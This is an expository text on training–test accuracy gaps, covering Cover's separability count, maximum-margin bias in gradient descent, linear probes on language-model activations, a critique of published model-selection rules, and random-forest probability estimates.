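AdaBoost reaches 100 per cent training accuracy by combining many members. A single linear classifier can reach it only if the training set is linearly separable, which can happen for two very different reasons. The sample may be small for its number of features, as with three mangoes on the chart, which a line can separate however they are labelled. Alternatively, the classes themselves may be linearly separable. If every good mango were softer than 0.5 and every bad one harder, a line would separate any number of them.

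Training accuracy is 100 per cent in both cases, but the gap can be as large as 50 percentage points in the first and close to zero in the second.

### Counting separable labellings

Thomas Cover's technical report *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964) counts how many of the 2ⁿ ways of labelling *n* points a flat boundary can produce. This result, usually dated to 1965, gives the sample size below which separability means little. The count depends on *n* and on *d*, the number of adjustable weights including the threshold, which is 3 on the mango chart. It assumes the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three mangoes on one line.

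Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the result by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of *n* mangoes that some line produces, and add a new mango. The line puts the new mango on one side or the other, so the old labelling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating line passes through the new mango, because a tiny shift of that line puts the mango on either side. Forcing the line through a given point uses up one weight. If *C*(*n*, *d*) is the number of separable labellings, then

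*C*(*n* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*n*, *d*) + *C*(*n*, *d* − 1)

Counting up from a single point, which has two labellings, gives the number of separable labellings of *n* points as a sum of binomial coefficients. Divided by 2ⁿ, this sum equals the chance that *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most *d* − 1 heads. For four mangoes on the chart, it is the chance that three tosses give at most two heads, which is 7/8, so a line can produce 14 of the 16 labellings. When *n* = 2*d*, there are 2*d* − 1 tosses, and getting at most *d* − 1 heads is exactly as likely as getting at least *d*. Random labels are therefore separable half the time.

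With 30 features and a threshold, *d* is 31 and the halfway point is 62 examples.

| Examples | Chance that random labels are separable (30 features and a threshold) |
|---|---|
| 31 | 100% |
| 50 | 96% |
| 62 | 50% |
| 75 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.006% |
| 569 | about 10⁻¹²¹ |

The last row matches the breast tumour data. Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian (1995), in *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)*, the notes that accompany the data, report that a flat boundary in all 30 features separates the 569 tumours. Chance can't explain that. The real labels are not coin tosses, since 212 tumours are malignant and 357 benign, but even among labellings with exactly that split, fewer than one in 10¹¹¹ are separable. (Orhan also gives a normal approximation to the count. It works well near *n* = 2*d*, but for this row it gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so extreme cases need the exact sum.)

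General position is a strong assumption for real measurements. The radius, perimeter and area of a cell nucleus, for example, nearly determine one another. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that the assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They prove that the number of separable labellings is then at most Cover's count for the dimension the points actually span. Dependence among features therefore cannot make accidental separation more likely, and 10⁻¹²¹ is an upper limit on its probability.

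So the two kinds of tumour really do differ, but they are not perfectly separable in the population. The best predictive accuracy that Wolberg and colleagues report is 97.5 per cent, estimated by repeated ten-fold cross-validation, for a plane that uses only three of the features. They found it by searching every set of one to four features, almost 32,000 sets, so the estimate could be too high for the same reason as the top score among the shopper's 20 settings. But the classifier then diagnosed 176 consecutive new patients correctly, which would happen only about 1 per cent of the time if its true accuracy were 97.5 per cent. Either the search barely inflated the estimate or the new patients were easier to diagnose.

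### The gap of an averaging classifier

For a simple classifier, we can calculate how the gap depends on the number of features and the distance between the classes. Suppose a shopper takes 100 measurements of each mango. Within each class, the measurements are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The good mangoes are centred on a point at distance *m* from the origin, and the bad ones on the point directly opposite. The best achievable accuracy is Φ(*m*), the probability that a standard normal variable is below *m*, which is 97.7 per cent for *m* = 2.

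Code a good mango as +1 and a bad one as −1. The classifier multiplies each training mango's measurements *xᵢ* by its label *yᵢ* and averages the results to get its weights:

*w* = (*y*₁*x*₁ + … + *yₙxₙ*) / *n*

The score of a mango with measurements *x* and label *y* is *y* times the dot product of *w* and *x*. The prediction is right when the score is positive. New mangoes have an average score of *m*².

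A training mango also meets itself in the average. Its own term is the sum of its squared measurements divided by *n*, which averages (*d* + *m*²)/*n* with *d* = 100. Each of the other *n* − 1 terms contributes only *m*²/*n* on average. The average training score is therefore *m*² + *d*/*n*, so a mango's own label raises its score by *d*/*n*. This is self-influence again, with an exact size. Training and test scores both have a standard deviation of about √(*m*² + *d*/*n*), which gives

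training accuracy ≈ Φ(√(*m*² + *d*/*n*))

test accuracy ≈ Φ(*m*² / √(*m*² + *d*/*n*))

| Distance *m* | Best achievable | Examples | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 92.1% | 50% | 42.1 |
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 67.3% | 50% | 17.3 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 50 | 99.3% | 94.9% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 500 | 98.0% | 97.5% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 50 | 99.999% | 99.992% | 0.007 |

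At distance 2 with 50 examples, a training mango's own label raises its average score from 4 to 6. The gap is 4.4 points because training accuracy is 1.6 points above the best achievable accuracy and test accuracy is 2.8 points below it. With 500 examples, the mango's own label adds only 0.2 and the gap almost closes. At a given distance, the gap depends only on the ratio of measurements to examples, so 1,000 measurements and 500 examples would give the same 4.4 points as 100 measurements and 50 examples.

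At distance 4 with 50 examples, a training example's own label still adds 2 to its score, but the average score is already 16. Very few scores are near zero, so the extra 2 changes almost no predictions. At distance 0 the labels are unrelated to the measurements, as in the shuffled-label check, so the whole gap comes from self-influence.

A flat boundary can separate any labelling of 50 mangoes with 100 measurements each, so the 50-example samples are separable even at distance 0. The 500-example sample at distance 2 is almost certainly separable too, although the classes overlap. Cover's count does not apply here, because the labels are not random. For large samples of this kind, the condition for separability is that *d*/*n* exceeds the minimum over *s* of the average of max(0, *U*)², where *U* is normal with mean −*ms* and variance 1 + *s*². When *m* is 0, the minimum is 1/2, which gives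 Cover's limit of 2*d* examples. When *m* is 2, it is about 0.048, so samples stay separable up to about 2,000 examples.

The best possible rule gets about 11 of the 500 mangoes wrong. A boundary that separates all 500 has therefore fitted about 11 labels that even that rule gets wrong, so its expected gap is at least 2.3 points, compared with 0.5 for averaging.

### Which separating boundary training finds

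If one flat boundary separates a sample, infinitely many do, and they can disagree about new examples. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if separating boundaries can put it in either class. The share of separable labellings that leave a new point ambiguous is *C*(*n*, *d* − 1)/*C*(*n*, *d*), by the argument that proved the count. With 31 weights, this share is about 80 per cent for 62 examples and 5.6 per cent for 569. The choice of boundary therefore matters most in small samples. Cover did not consider how training algorithms make that choice.

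Without a penalty on large weights, logistic regression has no best set of weights on separable data. If a set of weights separates the sample, doubling them all doubles every score and lowers the loss. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, therefore makes them grow without end. But the boundary depends only on the weights' direction, and *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) restates a theorem by Soudry and colleagues that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin boundary. This is the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible.

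The mechanism resembles AdaBoost's reweighting. Under the exponential loss, an example's influence on the next step is proportional to e^(−score). As the model's weights grow, the few examples closest to the boundary come to outweigh all the others, and the boundary moves away from them.

The direction of the weights converges very slowly to the maximum-margin direction. One minus the cosine of the angle between them shrinks roughly as 1/(log *t*)² after *t* steps, so cutting it to a quarter means squaring the number of steps, say from 1,000 to a million. In Bao's simulations the direction came close much sooner, while the weights were still growing slowly. Bao's proof for this early phase guarantees less than the simulations show. For examples within distance 1 of the origin and a margin of 0.04, it guarantees a cosine of about 0.2, compared with 0.04 from the classical analysis. Training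 accuracy may still be rising in the early steps. Once it settles at 100 per cent, any further change in the gap comes from test accuracy, as in AdaBoost's later rounds.

Other algorithms find other boundaries. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that scales the steps for each weight separately, includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that Adam approaches the ordinary maximum-margin boundary if the constant stays fixed, but a different one if it is removed. The second boundary has the largest margin among classifiers whose biggest single weight is capped, whereas the ordinary one caps the sum of squared weights. Capping only the biggest weight lets a classifier spread weight over every feature, so the second boundary probably suits problems where many features each carry a little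 information and does worse where only a few matter. Two linear classifiers can therefore both have perfect training accuracy on the same data but different gaps because of one optimiser setting.

The boundary with the largest margin is not guaranteed to predict best, because it depends on how the features are scaled. If the shopper records softness from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, distances on the chart change and so does the maximum-margin line, although the mangoes are the same. Preferring a large margin therefore assumes that the chosen scales are sensible.

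Still, the boundaries that algorithms find are much better than typical ones. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied the set of all boundaries that separate a sample from two normal classes like those above, when there are few examples per dimension. They proved that a separating boundary picked at random almost always has an accuracy on new data close to one typical value. They then compared this value with the accuracy of two algorithms in simulations with 3,000 dimensions, *m* = 1 and up to one example per dimension. One was gradient descent on the logistic loss, and the other looked for the separating direction with the highest average score. Both did significantly better than the typical boundary at every sample size.

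Solving their equations for 300 examples gives a test accuracy of about 53 per cent for the typical separating boundary, hardly better than guessing, and about 62 per cent for the averaging classifier. The best achievable with unlimited data is 84 per cent. The typical boundary fits every training label, so its gap is about 47 points.

Chen and El Alaoui's formula for the probability of each possible true direction, given the data, also implies that no method does better than averaging in this problem if all directions are equally likely beforehand. In the earlier case with 500 examples and *m* = 2, averaging misclassifies about ten training mangoes that a separating boundary would get right, yet on average no separating boundary predicts new mangoes better.

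Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney concluded in 2021 that good classifiers are abundant among those that fit the training data perfectly. Chen and El Alaoui trace their disagreement with this result to an assumption in the earlier analysis that holds only if the distance between the class centres grows with the dimension. In their analysis, the typical separating boundary also improves as the classes move apart. With more examples, the set of separating boundaries shrinks and the algorithms' advantage over a boundary chosen at random from it disappears.

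Experiments with neural networks also support this. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compares networks found by ordinary training with networks sampled at random from those that fit the training data equally well. The advantage of ordinary training generally shrank as the training set grew, in tests on two data sets and three kinds of network with up to 600 training examples.

### Linear probes on language-model activations

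A linear probe is a linear classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Researchers use probes to find out whether the activations carry particular information, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic. A medium-sized model may have 4,096 activations at each layer, which gives a probe 4,097 weights including the threshold. By Cover's count, the probe can then fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples, and random labels on 8,194 examples half the time. Labelled sets for probing are often smaller than that. A training accuracy of 100 per cent is then uninformative, and the gap equals the probe's test error.

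The effective limit may be lower. Häberle and Bölcskei show that most labellings stop being separable when the number of points reaches twice the smallest dimension that any component of the data spans. If activations lay exactly in a 500-dimensional subspace, random labels would stop being separable at about 1,000 examples. Real activations lie only near such subspaces, so a separating boundary would often still exist past that point, but with a tiny margin.

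In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that labelled activations are often nearly separable and that logistic regression without a penalty becomes unstable on them. They compared several kinds of probe on six language models and six data sets, training a separate probe for every layer. The table gives test accuracy averaged over all 36 combinations of model and data set.

| Probe | Average over layers | Best layer |
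|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two class averages | 74.7% | 82.7% |
| Logistic regression, preset penalty on large weights | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Logistic regression, penalty chosen on validation data | 81.9% | 86.6% |

The first probe is essentially the averaging classifier, which was optimal for the simulated mangoes but came last here, probably because activations are correlated and differ in variance, while the simulated measurements were independent and equally variable. Tuning the penalty added 3 points at the best layer and made the probes more stable. When the probes were refit after dropping a random fifth of the examples, the median absolute cosine of the angle between the directions was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with the preset one.

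Gao and colleagues also tested whether the ratio of examples to dimensions governs accuracy, as *d*/*n* does for the averaging classifier. They varied the number of examples while keeping the language model, data set and layer fixed. Their theoretical prediction, which uses this ratio, had a median correlation of 0.90 with the measured accuracy across 12 settings.

Held-out accuracy can also be misleading. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites three earlier studies in which linear probes reached high accuracy on control tasks with random labels, partly because activations have many dimensions. In Hewitt and Liang's version, each word has the same random label wherever it appears, so a probe can do well on held-out sentences by recognising words from the training data. Comparing its accuracy on the control task and the real task shows how much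 of its accuracy comes from this.

In another case, the classes were separable, but for an irrelevant reason. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that distinguished prompts calling for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). At layer 32 of 41, cross-validated accuracy was 100 per cent, so training accuracy could not exceed it and there was no gap. None of 5,000 random shuffles of the labels came close to that accuracy. But the three sets of prompts also differed in format, which explained the separation entirely, and the model's reasoning did not vary with the intended mode. Cross-validation and label shuffling can establish that classes differ in the collected data, but they cannot identify the difference.

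### A comparison on four data sets

Mohammad looked for a link between linear separability and the gap on tabular data. The study compares four single models and nine ensembles on data sets covering breast tumours, heart disease, diabetes among Pima women, and card fraud. The single models are logistic regression, nearest neighbours, a decision tree, and a support vector machine (SVM), a maximum-margin classifier, with an RBF kernel that lets it draw curved boundaries. The study used five-fold cross-validation with five seeds on the three smaller data sets, and tuned each model by trying two or three values per setting. The table shows the reported results and the training accuracy they imply.

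| Data (rows, features) | Model | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Implied training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours (569, 30) | SVM with curved boundary | 97.2% | 1.1 | 98.3% |
| | Logistic regression | 97.0% | 0.9 | 97.9% |
| | Random forest | 96.8% | 2.3 | 99.1% |
| Heart disease (1,025, 13) | XGBoost | 86.7% | 2.1 | 88.8% |
| | Random forest | 85.9% | 1.9 | 87.8% |
| | LightGBM | 85.6% | 2.4 | 88.0% |
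| | Logistic regression | 81.4% | 1.2 | 82.6% |
| Diabetes (768, 8) | Gradient boosting | 78.1% | 4.1 | 82.2% |
| | Random forest | 77.6% | 3.8 | 81.4% |
| | Logistic regression | 77.4% | 2.4 | 79.8% |

On the breast tumour data, the forest's gap is 1.4 points larger than logistic regression's. Its training accuracy is 1.2 points higher and its test accuracy is 0.2 points lower, but 569 cases are far too few to measure a 0.2-point difference. The forest therefore predicts new cases about as well as logistic regression, despite its larger gap.

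The logistic regression's implied training accuracy of 97.9 per cent means about ten errors on each training part of about 455 tumours. A flat boundary could have separated each part without error, because the full data set is linearly separable and so is any part of it. Mohammad's logistic regression has a penalty on large weights, which stops it from fitting the last few cases.

For heart disease, Mohammad attributes the forest's small gap to averaging, which reduces the high variance of single trees. But averaging alone can't explain a training accuracy of 88 per cent. Fully grown trees classify the examples they were trained on correctly, which would bring the forest's training accuracy close to 100 per cent on any data. The search over tree depth must therefore have chosen shallow trees, whose limited size kept training accuracy down. The test accuracy also suggests shallow trees, because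 nearly every row in this file has duplicates, so a forest that memorised its training rows would get nearly all the test rows right too.

The figures for the single tree on these data conflict. One passage gives it a training accuracy above 95 per cent and a gap of about 8 points, which puts its test accuracy at about 87 per cent or more, at least as good as the forest's. Another gives it a gap of 8.7 points and a test accuracy 5.4 points below the forest's, which implies a training accuracy of about 89 per cent. The paper's summary also puts the ensembles' advantage over linear models at 5 to 7 points, but in the table it ranges from 4.2 to 5.3 points.

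For diabetes, the text reports that some boosted models had a training accuracy above 95 per cent, a test accuracy of about 78 per cent and gaps of 5 to 6 points. Those accuracies imply a gap of at least 17 points. The table's entry for gradient boosting is consistent with a training accuracy of 82 per cent, so either the 95 per cent belongs to other settings and the reported gap is wrong, or the training figure is wrong. Gaps of 17 and 4 points would suggest quite different models, although the models would be equally useful if both had a test accuracy of 78 per cent.

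The statistical evidence has a similar problem. For the heart disease comparison, Mohammad reports Wilcoxon statistics above 25 "out of maximum 30". The largest possible value is 325 for 25 paired scores and 15 for five pairs, so no reading of the design gives a maximum of 30.

### The linearity score and the selection rules

To explain why linear models do well on some data and not others, Mohammad defines a linearity score:

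linearity score = test accuracy of a linear SVM / test accuracy of an SVM with a curved boundary

A ratio of two accuracies measures only whether a curved boundary helps, although Mohammad takes values near 1 to indicate linear separability. On data with random labels and equal classes, both SVMs would have a test accuracy of about 50 per cent, so the ratio would be about 1 even though no boundary of any shape separates the population. The ratio also doesn't show whether the sample is separable. Fifty random examples with 100 features are always separable, regardless of the two SVMs' accuracy on new data.

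The reported scores are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. The score for heart disease is 0.82. The curved SVM is not among the top three models there, so its accuracy was at most 85.6 per cent, which puts the linear SVM at 70 per cent or less. Logistic regression, which also draws a linear boundary, reached 81.4 per cent. The same calculation for diabetes puts the linear SVM at 69 per cent or less, against 77.4 for logistic regression. On the fraud data, Mohammad reports accuracies above 99.9 per cent for all models, so the score should be almost exactly 1, but the paper gives 0.91.

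A linear programming solver can test directly whether a sample is separable by searching for weights and a threshold that give every training example a score of at least 1. It either finds them or proves that none exist. Separability could easily be due to chance if *n* is below 2*d*, because random labels would often be separable too, but if *n* is far above 2*d*, the classes must differ. Held-out accuracy then estimates how well the boundary separates the population.

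Mohammad estimates noise as the standard deviation of logistic regression's accuracy over five folds. This estimate has a different flaw, because most of it is sampling error, which depends on the size of the folds.

| Data | Reported noise estimate | Standard error expected from fold size alone |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Heart disease | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Diabetes | 0.041 | 0.034 |

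With ten times as many patients and equally noisy labels, the estimate for the diabetes data would fall to about 0.013, and the data would look almost as clean as the breast tumour data.

The paper turns these measures into rules for choosing a model, applied in order.

| Condition | Recommended model | Data set in the study that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity score above 0.95 and noise estimate below 0.02 | Logistic regression or SVM with curved boundary | Breast tumours |
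| Linearity score below 0.85 | Random forest or XGBoost | Heart disease |
| Noise estimate above 0.035 | Logistic regression, unless an ensemble is more than 2 points better with *p* < 0.05 | Diabetes |
| One class more than 100 times as common as the other | XGBoost or CatBoost with extra weight on the rare class | Card fraud |
| None of these | Whichever of logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost does best in cross-validation | None |

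Mohammad derived the first four rules from four data sets, and each rule fits exactly one of them. The rules therefore have a perfect training score, but their test score is unknown because there was no fifth data set to test them on. The last row needs no thresholds and takes little more work than the others, because an analyst must already cross-validate two SVMs to compute the linearity score.

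## Choosing and reporting a model when gaps differ

The last of Mohammad's selection rules, which picks the candidate that does best in cross-validation, works on any data set and needs no linearity score. An analyst who follows it chooses between models by their held-out scores and uses the gap only to decide what to try next. The held-out score already reflects any accuracy lost to overfitting on new data, so penalizing a model for a large gap would count that loss twice.

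### The selection procedure

1. Choose a measure that fits the model's use. Accuracy will do if only the labels matter and no class is rare. If people will act on the predicted probabilities, use log loss or the Brier score.
2. Set the test fold aside and divide the remaining data into inner folds. Give every candidate the same inner folds, and include a simple candidate such as logistic regression.
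3. Record each candidate's training score and held-out score, and whether it got each held-out example right.
4. Compare candidates example by example. If one model is right and the other wrong on *b* of *n* examples, and the reverse happens on *c*, their accuracies differ by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c*)/*n*.
5. Use the training score and the gap to choose the next change.
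6. Keep the change only if the held-out score improves by clearly more than the standard error. Otherwise keep the version that is cheaper or easier to explain.
7. When changes stop helping, score the chosen model once on the test fold.

In step 5, a low training score with a small gap suggests that the model needs more capacity, such as deeper trees, extra features or a weaker penalty on large weights. A large gap suggests that it needs more regularisation (anything that restrains the fit, such as larger leaves or fewer boosting rounds) or more data. Regularisation takes minutes to test. One way to check whether more data would help is to train the same model on half the examples. If the held-out score is much lower than with all of them, collecting more is probably worthwhile.

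The standard error in step 4 accounts only for variation from the choice of test examples. Statistical tests on fold scores need the correction described in "Measuring the gap reliably". For a random forest, out-of-bag accuracy can replace the inner folds, although Janitza and Hornung question using it to choose the number of features per split when samples are small.

### An example with three models

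Suppose the shopper now has 2,000 labelled mangoes with a noise rate of 10 per cent, which the shopper doesn't know. The table shows invented results for three models on the same inner folds.

| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Gap (points) | Training above best | Held-out below best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.0% | 83.5% | 0.5 | −6.0 | 6.5 |
| Boosted trees | 91.0% | 87.0% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
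| Random forest | 100% | 88.5% | 11.5 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

Choosing the model with the smallest gap would mean choosing logistic regression, which mislabels 50 more mangoes per thousand than the forest does. The forest leads the boosted trees by only 1.5 points. Suppose that, of the 2,000 test mangoes, the forest alone labels 90 correctly and the boosted trees alone label 60 correctly. The standard error of the difference is then √150/2,000, or 0.6 points, so the lead is about two and a half standard errors. If the shopper had tested the two models on separate sets of 2,000 mangoes, the standard error would have been 1.0 points and the same lead would have been much less convincing.

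The shopper then tries one change to each model.

| Change | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Gap (points) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: add the squares of colour and softness | 84.0 → 87.5% | 83.5 → 87.0% | 0.5 → 0.5 | Keep |
| Boosted trees: allow deeper trees | 91.0 → 94.0% | 87.0 → 87.9% | 4.0 → 6.1 | Keep |
| Random forest: at least ten mangoes per leaf | 100 → 92.0% | 88.5 → 88.4% | 11.5 → 3.6 | Reject |

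Logistic regression had low training accuracy and almost no gap, so it needed more capacity. Adding squared features allowed a curved boundary around the good mangoes in the middle of the chart. The deeper boosted trees have a larger gap than the shallower ones but classify 18 more held-out mangoes correctly. They are worth keeping if the two versions disagree about few mangoes (with 60 disagreements, the gain is 2.3 standard errors). Larger leaves removed two-thirds of the forest's gap but changed the number of held-out mangoes it classified correctly by only two, which is no improvement for a shopper who needs only labels.

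Doubling the training data to 1,000 mangoes raised the forest's held-out accuracy by 1.2 points to 87.3 per cent. Another doubling would probably add less. The forest is at most 1.5 points below the best achievable accuracy, but the shopper can't tell this from the 11.5-point gap, which would look the same if the noise rate were zero and a better model could remove all of it.

### A perfect training score in text classification

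In *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose*, Janicijevic (2026) found a similar ranking on real sentences. She or he trained classifiers to sort 3,300 sentences of Slovenian prose into five styles, such as descriptive, introspective and causal. The main measure was macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. The table shows the results of five-fold cross-validation.

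| Classifier | Training F1 | Held-out F1 | Gap in F1 (points) | Held-out accuracy | Gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.865 | 0.805 | 6.0 | 91.03% | 2.27 |
| Linear SVM | 0.957 | 0.869 | 8.7 | 94.39% | 3.17 |
| Random forest | 1.000 | 0.947 | 5.3 | 96.15% | 3.85 |

The forest classified every training sentence correctly and did best on held-out sentences in both accuracy and macro F1. Its gap was the largest of the three models in accuracy but the smallest in macro F1, so an analyst who chose the model with the smallest gap would have picked a different one depending on the measure. The rarest style, political and legal statements, makes up about 3 per cent of the sentences but counts for a fifth of macro F1. In a separate test on 660 sentences, logistic regression found 9 of the 22 sentences in this style and the forest found 18.

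On that single test split, the linear SVM was more accurate than the forest, 95.6 to 95.3 per cent, a difference of two test sentences. In cross-validation, the forest was more accurate.

The data favoured the forest because a program labelled the sentences by applying rules in a fixed order, for example marking a sentence as introspective if it contained a word for thinking or feeling. A decision tree is also a sequence of such tests, and the classifiers' features record the information these rules use, namely the dictionary forms of words and their grammatical roles. Labels produced by rules also contain almost no noise, so the forest had hardly any wrong labels to memorise. The study is good evidence that a model with a perfect training score can also have the best held-out score, but it provides little evidence about data with noisy labels.

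Without label noise, the best achievable accuracy is close to 100 per cent, and most of the forest's gap is error that more data can reduce. When Janicijevic used all 9,253 sentences, the forest's test accuracy rose from 95.3 to 98.0 per cent.

Janicijevic also reports that an automated search over the forest's settings raised F1 on the smaller sample from 0.942 to 0.985. The best setting the paper names is 150 trees instead of 100, a change that would rarely make so much difference. If the search compared settings by their scores on the test sentences, 0.985 is too high for the same reason as the shopper's best score from 20 settings.

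### The case for preferring a small gap

Some analysts prefer the model with the smaller gap even when its test accuracy is slightly lower, because a model that relies heavily on individual training examples may change its predictions for many people after each retraining. It may also do worse when the inputs change, because it has learned details that hold only in the old data. Banks must also justify their models to regulators, who have reason to be wary of a near-perfect score on past loans.

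*Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) treats a large gap as a likely sign of overfitting. The paper, from the model risk group at the bank Wells Fargo, compares forests, XGBoost and neural networks on simulated data with 50,000 or 500,000 examples. Forests had the largest gaps and generally the worst test scores, and partly for these reasons the paper leaves them out of its later comparisons.

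Here the gap and the test scores agreed, but the gap added no information beyond the test scores. For two-class outcomes, the forests' loss in AUC was modest. Liu and colleagues suspect that their tuning chose trees too shallow to capture the full pattern. They say deeper trees might have predicted better but could have made the overfitting worse. A better forest could therefore have had a larger gap.

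In *Behavior of Hyper-Parameters for Selected Machine Learning Algorithms*, Bhattacharyya, Vaughan and Nair (2022), three members of the same group, examined whether a model with a smaller gap is more robust. They trained about 1,500 to 7,000 versions of each method on each data set, covering home loans, personal loans and hourly bicycle rentals. Forests with large gaps did not necessarily have higher validation error. On the bicycle data, where the target is the logarithm of the number of rentals, they compared the version with the lowest validation error to one with a smaller gap. The table gives squared errors, so the gap is validation error minus training error.

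| Model | Training error | Validation error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, best | 0.030 | 0.176 | 0.146 |
| Forest, alternative | 0.134 | 0.194 | 0.061 |
| XGBoost, best | 0.045 | 0.149 | 0.104 |
| XGBoost, alternative | 0.229 | 0.254 | 0.026 |

The best forest had more than twice the gap of its alternative, whose validation error was 10 per cent higher. To test robustness, Bhattacharyya and colleagues made random changes of increasing size to the inputs and measured how well each forest still predicted. The two forests behaved similarly, so the researchers could not conclude that the one with the smaller gap was more robust.

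For XGBoost, the best version was less robust than its alternative, which supports the preference for small gaps. But the alternative's validation error was 71 per cent higher on unchanged inputs. It used half as many trees, and shallower ones. A less flexible model's predictions tend to change less when its inputs change, and the predictions of a model that always predicts the average do not change at all. For neural networks, the best version was the more robust of the two. The result was therefore different for each of the three methods, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend a separate robustness check before settling on a model.

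In the bicycle data, forests that considered only 3 of the 11 features at each split had large gaps, and the most extreme also had high validation errors. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that these forests often missed the important features and suffered from bias, so the remedy was to consider more features at each split. An analyst who took the large gap as a sign of too much flexibility might have restricted the splits further.

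*Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, which compared forests with logistic regression, grew out of an earlier project that is relevant to changes in the population. That project trained several kinds of model on 5,909 women with ovarian tumours and tested them on 3,199 others in an external validation. On a version of AUC for several outcomes, the forest scored 0.93 in training, while the other models scored between 0.47 and 0.70. On the external patients, the forest scored 0.54 and the others between 0.41 and 0.55. The forest had by far the largest drop but finished almost level with the best model.

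An analyst who worries about stability, robustness or performance on a new population can test them directly instead of inferring them from the gap. Retraining on several resamples, as described earlier, tests stability. Holding out the latest year or a whole hospital tests performance on a new population. If two models still do equally well on these checks, choosing the one with the smaller gap does no harm.

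### Probability estimates

A perfect training fit is more of a problem when people use the predicted probabilities, not just the labels. Olson and Wyner (2018), in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, show how a forest can get the labels right and the probabilities badly wrong. They simulated 1,000 training points with 50 features, only one of which affected the label. The probability of label 1 was 0.7 when that feature was positive and 0.3 when it was negative, so no classifier can have an error rate below 30 per cent.

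One forest considered 30 random features at each split, and another considered only one. Both had the lowest possible test error, 30 per cent. The 30-feature forest's probabilities clustered around the correct values of 0.3 and 0.7, but the other forest's were close to 0.5. The fully grown trees in both forests fit nearly all the training labels, so the gap was also practically the same, about 30 points. Neither the accuracy nor the gap shows which forest gives better probabilities.

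The forest's probability is a weighted average of training labels, as in the calculation of effective parameters, and this explains the failure. Consider a new point with a true probability of 0.7. If a share *w* of the weight falls on training points from the correct half of the space, the forest's probability is on average

0.7*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.4*w*

When a split considers only one random feature, it usually cuts on an irrelevant one, and many of the training points in the leaf come from the wrong half. If a share *w* = 0.6 of the points come from the correct half, the predicted probability is 0.54. This is above one half, so the predicted label is still the best possible, but the probability is far from the 0.7 it would be with *w* = 1.

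The Brier score detects the difference. Its expected value for the prediction 0.54 is 0.7 × 0.46² + 0.3 × 0.54² = 0.236, compared with 0.210 for the correct prediction of 0.7 and 0.250 for always predicting 0.5. The forest with *w* = 0.6 achieves only about a third of the possible improvement over a prediction that ignores the inputs. Olson and Wyner conclude that the settings need tuning for probabilities, even when they hardly affect the predicted labels.

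#### Peaks around training patients

In its main case, the medical study trained a forest of fully or nearly fully grown trees on 5,900 women to estimate the probability of five types of ovarian tumour from age, a blood marker and five ultrasound features. Maps of the predictions show a peak of probability around each training patient who had a given tumour type. Where many such patients are close together, the peaks merge into a broad area of raised probability that reflects a real pattern. An isolated peak is noise, but it does little damage because a new patient seldom falls in exactly the same place. Logistic regression produces a smooth surface instead.

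The peaks make training probabilities almost meaningless. Suppose a fifth of the patients with certain features have a malignant tumour, and the trees that did not train on a given patient predict 0.2. With fully grown trees, the forest's probabilities are:

| Patient | Forest's probability |
|---|---|
| Training patient with a malignant tumour | 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.2 = 0.71 |
| Training patient with a benign tumour | 0.368 × 0.2 = 0.07 |
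| New patient | 0.20 |

The training AUC is 1 because every malignant training case ranks above every benign one, but the forest cannot separate the same patients when they are left out of training.

The study simulated 192 combinations of 48 kinds of data, two training-set sizes and two minimum leaf sizes, and drew 1,000 training sets for each. The kinds of data differed in the type, number and correlation of the features, the strength of their relationship with the outcome, and how evenly they contributed to it. Most training AUCs were close to 1, and the median shortfall in test AUC compared with the true model was 0.025. The next table separates the combinations where the forest had an almost perfect training AUC.

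| Median training AUC | Combinations | Median shortfall in test AUC | Median squared error of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 114 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Below 0.99 | 78 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

A near-perfect training score went with slightly worse predictions. The squared errors correspond to typical errors in the probability of about 10 percentage points with a near-perfect training score and 8 without one.

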